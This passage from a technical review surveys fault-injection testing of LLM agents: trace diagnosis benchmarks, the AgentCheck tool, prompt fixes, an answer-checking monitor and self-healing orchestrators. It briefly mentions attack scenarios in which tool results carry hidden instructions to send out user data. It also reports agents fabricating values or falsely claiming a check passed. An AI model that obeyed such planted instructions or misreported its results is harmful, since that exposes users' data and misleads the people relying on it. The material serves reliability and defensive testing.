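Real checkers can miss such gaps even when they could find them. In one of Zhou and colleagues' runs, the verifier accepted a worker's message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The same mistake can go unnoticed when a run succeeds. In a smaller test of the flat arrangement, every run with a fault succeeded, but in 97.2% of them an agent had accepted incorrect evidence.

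*From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) models how errors spread by measuring how each agent responds to wrong input, then combining those responses along the route the messages take. For example, suppose the worker follows a faulty message 80% of the time, and the checker, working from the customer's request, misses half of the resulting errors. The error then gets through in 40% of runs. If the checker has only the same shortened message as the worker, the figure could be close to 80%.

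### Finding the fault in a trace

After a failed run, an engineer may have hundreds of trace entries and no idea which component broke. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can find the fault. Its benchmark, AgentChaosBench, has 275 traces from five systems. Each system ran on five inputs for each of ten faults and on five without a fault. All the agents used one small model, Qwen3.5-9B. The researchers removed every sign of the injector from the traces and checked that each fault had fired.

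The best of the five models tested as observers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, named the right fault as its first guess in 24.8% of the faulty traces. The four Qwen models did so in 14% to 19%, and random guessing would give about 9%. In the traces that had a component to identify, DeepSeek named the right one in 31%, and both fault and component in 22%. The next table shows how often the right fault was among an observer's first three guesses, out of 25 traces each. For the clean traces, it shows how often the observer recognised that there was no fault.

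| Fault | Qwen3-14B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tool returns an error | 25 | 24 |
| Message between agents times out | 20 | 23 |
| Slow message between agents | 13 | 7 |
| Slow tool | 9 | 11 |
| Same call repeated | 6 | 2 |
| Call sent to the wrong tool | 5 | 3 |
| Task sent to the wrong agent | 3 | 10 |
| Oversized response | 1 | 0 |
| Altered tool output | 5 | 4 |
| Safety check bypassed | 1 | 1 |
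| No fault | 24 | 22 |

Explicit errors account for more than half of DeepSeek's correct guesses. Its poor result on repeated calls is surprising, because the traces showed how many times each identical call occurred. A few lines of code could flag three identical calls, but Zhang and colleagues left rule-based detectors for later work. The scores therefore measure how well these models read traces without special preparation, which is a lower standard than the best diagnosis available would set.

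The observers usually worked from a shortened trace with one line per entry. Full traces had a median length of about 108,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), and giving them to DeepSeek cost nearly nine times as much without improving its accuracy. In a second run, DeepSeek gave a different first guess on 48% of the traces, although its overall accuracy hardly changed.

A clean trace of the same task raised Qwen3-14B's detection of oversized responses by 55 percentage points and of slow tools by 35. It didn't help with altered outputs or bypassed safety checks. Zhang and colleagues explain that the safety check approves a harmless request in the clean run too, so bypassing it changes nothing and no observer could detect the bypass.

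### Diagnosis during and after the run

Diagnosing a fault as an observer is a different task from handling it as the running agent. The observer has the whole record, including timings and messages between other agents, but can't try anything. The running agent sees only what has reached it so far, and may not notice a 15-second tool delay that stands out in a trace. But it can repeat a call or consult another source, and it needs a less precise diagnosis. The agents that recovered from a lost tool result by reading another table didn't have to know why the result was missing.

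Noticing a fault during a run may not be enough to remove it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs of agent groups. In a third of them, an agent detected the fault but never removed its effects. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out successful recoveries.

Most work on diagnosing failures after a run studies the agents' own mistakes rather than injected faults. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the step to be identified as the earliest one whose error made the system fail. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that every method it compared found the responsible agent much more often than the exact step.

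Fault injection can supply labeled examples for training models to diagnose failures. According to *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026), AgenTracer trains a small model on failures that its developers created partly by injecting faults. But the evaluator knows only where the injected fault is, not whether it caused the failure. If a worker agent misses a price limit because a message was truncated, and then also books the wrong passenger, the second mistake may be the cause even though the truncation is labeled as the cause. Replaying the run with the full message would show whether it still fails.

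## Testing a fix against the same fault

A developer who finds a fault that makes an agent fail can inject it again to test a fix. Suppose the flight search returns only six of its 14 flights, omitting one at 9:40 on Thursday, and the agent tells the customer that nothing leaves that morning. The developer adds a program that compares the number of flights returned with the stated total. If the agent finds the 9:40 flight when the test is repeated, the program may have helped, but the agent may also have succeeded by chance, or the airline may have changed its timetable between the two runs.

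### The procedure

To rule out these other explanations, the developer keeps everything the same except the fix.

1. Run the agent without a fault and record every tool call and response.
2. Run it again on the recorded responses with one of them altered, often enough to see how frequently it fails.
3. Add the fix and repeat those runs with the identical alteration.
4. Run the agent with the fix and without the fault, to look for new harm.

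A developer may want to skip the last step, because clean runs can't show the improvement the fix is meant to produce. Suppose the four sets of runs give these success rates.

| | Without the fix | With the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Complete list | 90% | 84% |
| Truncated list | 40% | 70% |

The fix adds 30 points when the list is truncated and subtracts 6 when it is complete. It therefore improves the agent overall only if more than one run in six contains a truncated list, and a search tool that truncated lists that often would be very unreliable.

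Keeping the fault identical also takes care. If the fault hits the second call to the search tool and the fix adds an extra search, the fault will hit a different request. If the fix makes the agent avoid the search tool, the fault won't fire. The developer should compare the injector's receipts from steps 2 and 3 before comparing the results.

### AgentCheck

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) presents an open-source tool, released in July, that automates the first three steps for agents that use MCP. It stores each response under the called tool's name, the arguments and the position of the call. In later runs it returns the stored response to every matching call, except the one the developer has chosen to alter. When the agent departs from the recorded run, its new calls go to the real tools. The agent then gets real responses, but live data can change between runs and live writes have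 real effects. Mazumder and Lia intend this live mode for read-only or sandboxed servers.

The tool comes with 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 faults. Four faults are tool errors (timeout, server error, refused permission, renamed field) and four are faulty data (stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty results). The other four are attacks, such as a tool result with hidden instructions to send out the user's data. Mazumder and Lia tested four models, none of them among the current best, and ran one of the four in two harnesses.

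| Agent | Tool errors, of 40 | Faulty data, of 40 | Attacks, of 40 | Total, of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, ReAct | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct tool calls | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

Every agent did worst on faulty data. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population, and the injector replaced the 2024 figure with the one from the 2011 census. The result still showed the year, but three of the five agents presented the old figure as current.

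Fixed rules determine which runs pass, and they may be too lenient. DeepSeek failed only 15 of 120 scenarios under these rules, but a language-model judge flagged 55% of its runs for treating faulty data as correct. Mazumder and Lia regard the judge's figure as an upper limit. The gap is large enough that developers should read some of the passing runs.

### Fixes for the weakest agent

Mazumder and Lia then tried several fixes on the Llama agent, again with ten scenarios per fault. The table shows results for two of the fixes and two sets of results without a fix, one of which comes from the comparison above.

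| Fault | No fix, earlier comparison | No fix, this test | Automatic retry | Filter for hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 3 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Server error | 8 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Permission denied | 5 | 3 | 10 | 2 |
| Stale data | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Contradictory data | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| Irrelevant result | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Empty result | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The filter seems to double the passes on server errors, from five to ten, although it has no obvious way to repair one. The unmodified agent had passed eight of these scenarios in the earlier comparison, so much of the gain may be chance. The model ran at temperature 0, and a repeat of 36 scenarios had given identical results, but that evidently didn't guarantee a stable baseline.

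The retry fix has a clearer explanation. In one run, a schedule-checking tool timed out and the agent claimed that the schedule was valid. With the fix, the software around the tool repeated the call and the agent received the real answer. However, the injector alters only one call, so a retry always works. This is reasonable for a timeout, but it also explains why retrying "solved" all ten refused permissions. A real refusal would normally persist, and the fix would only repeat a forbidden request.

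AgentCheck reports a fix as confirmed if every check that failed before now passes. In the published procedure, a check that used to pass and now fails doesn't affect this verdict, and the tool doesn't run the fixed agent without the fault. A developer can fill both gaps by running all the checks again on the fixed agent, with and without the fault. Mazumder and Lia warn that the verdict applies to one fault in one scenario and doesn't certify the agent as robust.

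### Three prompts compared

The cheapest fix is an extra instruction. Three studies tried one, with very different results.

| Study | What the instruction tells the agent | Explicit faults | Silent faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | After every call, briefly check whether the result is what you expected | No clear change | Detection went from 60.6% to 59.6% |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Report unavailable data, and never invent a value that no tool returned | Fabrication fell from 15% to 6% with locked files and from 13% to 7% with refused logins | Fabrication went from 38% to 40% with partial results |
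| Zhu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Tools may fail or return odd data. Check fields, values and types, consider other tools, and stop if no route is left | Success rose from 49% to 76% (transient) and from 27% to 40% (permanent) | Success rose from 6% to 28% (transient) and from 6% to 25% (permanent) |

Kraishan tested the request for checks only on the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, where it didn't change recovery or false alarms either. The honesty instruction lowered fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, while the share of correct answers barely changed (45.6% to 44.9%).

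The failure-aware prompt from ToolMaze gives the agent far more information about the test. It includes a warning that tools may fail, a description of what corrupted data look like and a list of the responses that the benchmark counts as recovery. It also includes a sample answer for an abandoned task, in which a pricing tool still returns corrupted data after a retry and no alternative exists. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the agent learning the scoring rules.

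Wording alone can't explain the results, because the same prompt had very different effects on different models. Under silent transient faults, it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success from 7% to 43% but left MiniMax-M2.7 at 9%. The studies also used different silent faults. ToolMaze's corrupted results look absurd, while some of Kraishan's could pass for normal. To find out which prompt works best, someone would have to test all three on the same models and tasks, along with a fourth containing only a statement that tools can fail.

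A developer may legitimately warn a real agent that its tools are unreliable, but the warning might make the agent abandon sound work. The evidence from ToolMaze on this is unclear. Zhu and colleagues write that they used the failure-aware prompt only in runs with faults, yet they report a fault-free success rate for each prompt. The two rates differ by at most 3.5 points for any model, and the direction of the difference varies by model. If the rate listed for the failure-aware prompt did come from runs with that prompt, the warning did no visible harm.

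### A monitor that checks the answer

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a check outside the agent. In their first design, a second model judged whether the final answer was fabricated. Of its 118 vetoes, 46 rejected wrong answers and 39 rejected correct ones, because the second model had no way to determine the right answer either.

In the final design, once an error has appeared in a run, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the four agents, reviews each step. It may add advice to the agent's next turn, up to five times per run. The monitor then runs up to four checks on the final answer.

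1. For a sum, average or count, a program recalculates the result from the rows the agent retrieved.
2. For other values, a program looks for them in the tool results and objects if none of them appears there.
3. If the answer contains no value to check, the monitor asks the agent to restate its result.
4. In the remaining cases, the second model checks whether the agent has answered a different question from the one asked.

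If the monitor objects to an answer, the agent gets one chance to revise and resubmit it. The objection doesn't block the answer, so the agent can keep a correct answer that the monitor wrongly rejected.

The table compares the monitor with the honesty instruction on the same tasks and faults. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how often the agent was right when it stated a result.

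| Version | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure | Stated answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% | 72% |
| Honesty instruction | 44.9% | 13.7% | 41.4% | 77% |
| Monitor without check 4 | 54.7% | 13.4% | 31.9% | 80% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 33.0% | 84% |

The monitor is the better fix because it also helped agents finish tasks. The weaker agents gained most, with Llama-3.1-8B rising from 19% to 39% correct and DeepSeek-V4 from 68% to 74%. Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its rate of correct answers also fell by 5.7 points. The program that recalculates totals misread some tasks, such as those that asked for a converted total, and rejected correct answers to them.

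The monitor missed most truncated data. Fabrication after a partial result fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and without check 4 it was 40.7%. In 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, the monitor never acted. When the agent read only part of the revenue table, it reported $32,000. Adding up the rows it received gives the same total, so recomputing the sum doesn't reveal the missing rows. The step-by-step review doesn't help either, because it begins only after an error, and a truncated result contains none. A check against the source, such as the number of rows in the file, could catch the truncation.

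### Recovery in code

A developer can also have a program handle recovery instead of the model. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (Babu and Agrawal, 2026) describes one that runs the agent's steps and monitors them for signs of failure. The program classifies each failure and looks up the remedy for that class. For example, it repeats a call that timed out, repairs rejected arguments and fetches stale data again. It makes a limited number of recovery attempts, and a verifier checks the result.

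In a simulation with 100 tasks and no live model, the self-healing program completed 98.8% of runs. A program that only retried completed 94.5%, one that started again with a new plan completed 93.8%, and one with no recovery completed 70.1%. The self-healing program's advantage shrank as the programs got more attempts. With one attempt, it succeeded in 94.0% of runs and the retrying program in 85.3%. With five, they succeeded in 100% and 99.2%.

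The tests with a live model showed no such advantage. The self-healing, retrying and replanning programs each completed all 30 of their runs, so the tasks were too easy to show a difference between them. The verifier made a difference of one run in 30. In the simulation it had reduced undetected wrong results from 17.6% to zero, but checking results is easier for invented tasks with known answers than for real data.

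In the simulation, the verifier did not improve the success rate when faults produced visible errors. The rate was 99.3% with or without it, and removing it cut the average number of calls per task from 3.3 to 2.3. A developer could save money by running the verifier only where silent faults are likely.

### Training, and faults the agent has never seen

The last option is to change the model. *PALADIN* (2025) trains agents on recorded runs that contain injected tool errors and successful recoveries. According to Kraishan, this training raised the recovery rate from 23.75% for untrained agents to 89.86%.

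This is a very large improvement, but an untrained model is a weak baseline. *PALADIN* also compares its agent with one trained only on successful runs, one trained to correct invalid calls, and one that can consult recovery instructions with a probability of 0.7. The last comparison depends partly on that probability, which the researchers chose.

The two recovery rates also can't show whether the agent has learned to recover in general or to recognise the errors in its training data. For example, an agent trained on timeouts from the booking-change tool in which the booking never changed may have learned to recognise only those timeouts. Testing the agent on *held-out* faults, which the developer keeps out of training and every prompt and recovery rule, can distinguish the two.

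| What is new in the test | Example | What an agent that fails may have learned |
|---|---|---|
| The wording | "No response from server" | To react to the words "timed out" |
| The tool | A timeout from the flight search | A routine for one tool |
| The hidden outcome | A timeout after the booking has changed | To repeat every call that times out |
| The kind of fault | A truncated list of flights | To respond only to error messages |

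The third row is the most dangerous, because the agent would score perfectly on the faults it was trained on and still charge real customers twice. Testing it only on new tasks wouldn't reveal this if the injector still produced the same timeouts.

In a smaller study, *Beyond Success Rate*, Lewandowska fine-tuned the older model ToolLLaMA-7B on injected faults and reports that recovery rose from 35.7% to 51.8%. The test faults came from the same catalogue as the training faults, so the result doesn't show whether the model can recover from unfamiliar ones. The paper doesn't give the trained model's success rate without faults. It also gives little detail about how many examples or runs were involved, so the result is weak evidence even for familiar faults.

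### How a fix can pass without helping

Prompts and programs can be tailored to known faults as closely as trained models can. The instructions for Kaynar and colleagues' monitor give a recovery strategy for eight of the nine faults their injector produces. Babu and Agrawal's table of remedies covers all seven of their faults. Neither result shows how the system would handle a fault that wasn't listed in advance.

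A fix can also cause false alarms, which the fabrication rate doesn't show. An agent that always reports its data as unavailable never fabricates anything, so a fall in fabrication counts as progress only if the agent still gives as many correct answers. False alarms are best measured in runs without injected faults, where every objection to a correct answer is a mistake. The published results for the monitor cover only runs with faults.

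A fix may also succeed just because it makes more model calls. The monitor made an average of 6.4 extra calls per run, while the agent took about 11 steps. Kaynar and colleagues didn't test how well the agents would do with a second attempt, or how well Claude Sonnet 4.6 would do the tasks itself. Babu and Agrawal compared programs with equal numbers of recovery attempts, but with one attempt, their self-healing program used 3.13 calls per task, while retrying used 2.15. Retrying with two attempts succeeded almost as often (93.8%) as self-healing with one (94.0%).

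### An acceptance rule

The rule below is for 80 tasks, each run with and without the fix. It uses 95% confidence intervals from resampling whole tasks.

| Test | Runs per task, in each version | Accept the fix if |
|---|---|---|
| Known fault | 5 | The whole interval for the change in success is above zero |
| Held-out fault | 5 | The whole interval for the change in success is above zero |
| No fault | 10 | The whole interval for the change in success is above −5 points |
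| False alarms | The same clean runs | The fix interrupts or misleads the agent in at most 16 of 800 runs (2%) |
| False reports | The runs with faults | They are no more common than before, under either fault |
| Cost | The same clean runs | The average number of model and tool calls rises by at most 20% |

This takes 3,200 runs. Clean runs need more repetitions because ruling out a five-point loss is harder than detecting a ten-point gain. Under the assumptions of the earlier sample-size calculation, a fix that adds ten points under both faults and does no harm has an 80% to 85% chance of passing each of the first three tests. It would pass all three only about 60% of the time, so a developer who must avoid rejecting a good fix needs more tasks.

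If a fix exceeds the cost limit, the developer can still accept it if it outperforms the unmodified agent given the same number of extra calls. The other thresholds depend on how much harm a mistake would do. For an agent that pays invoices, one additional duplicate payment may be enough reason to reject a fix that passes every row.
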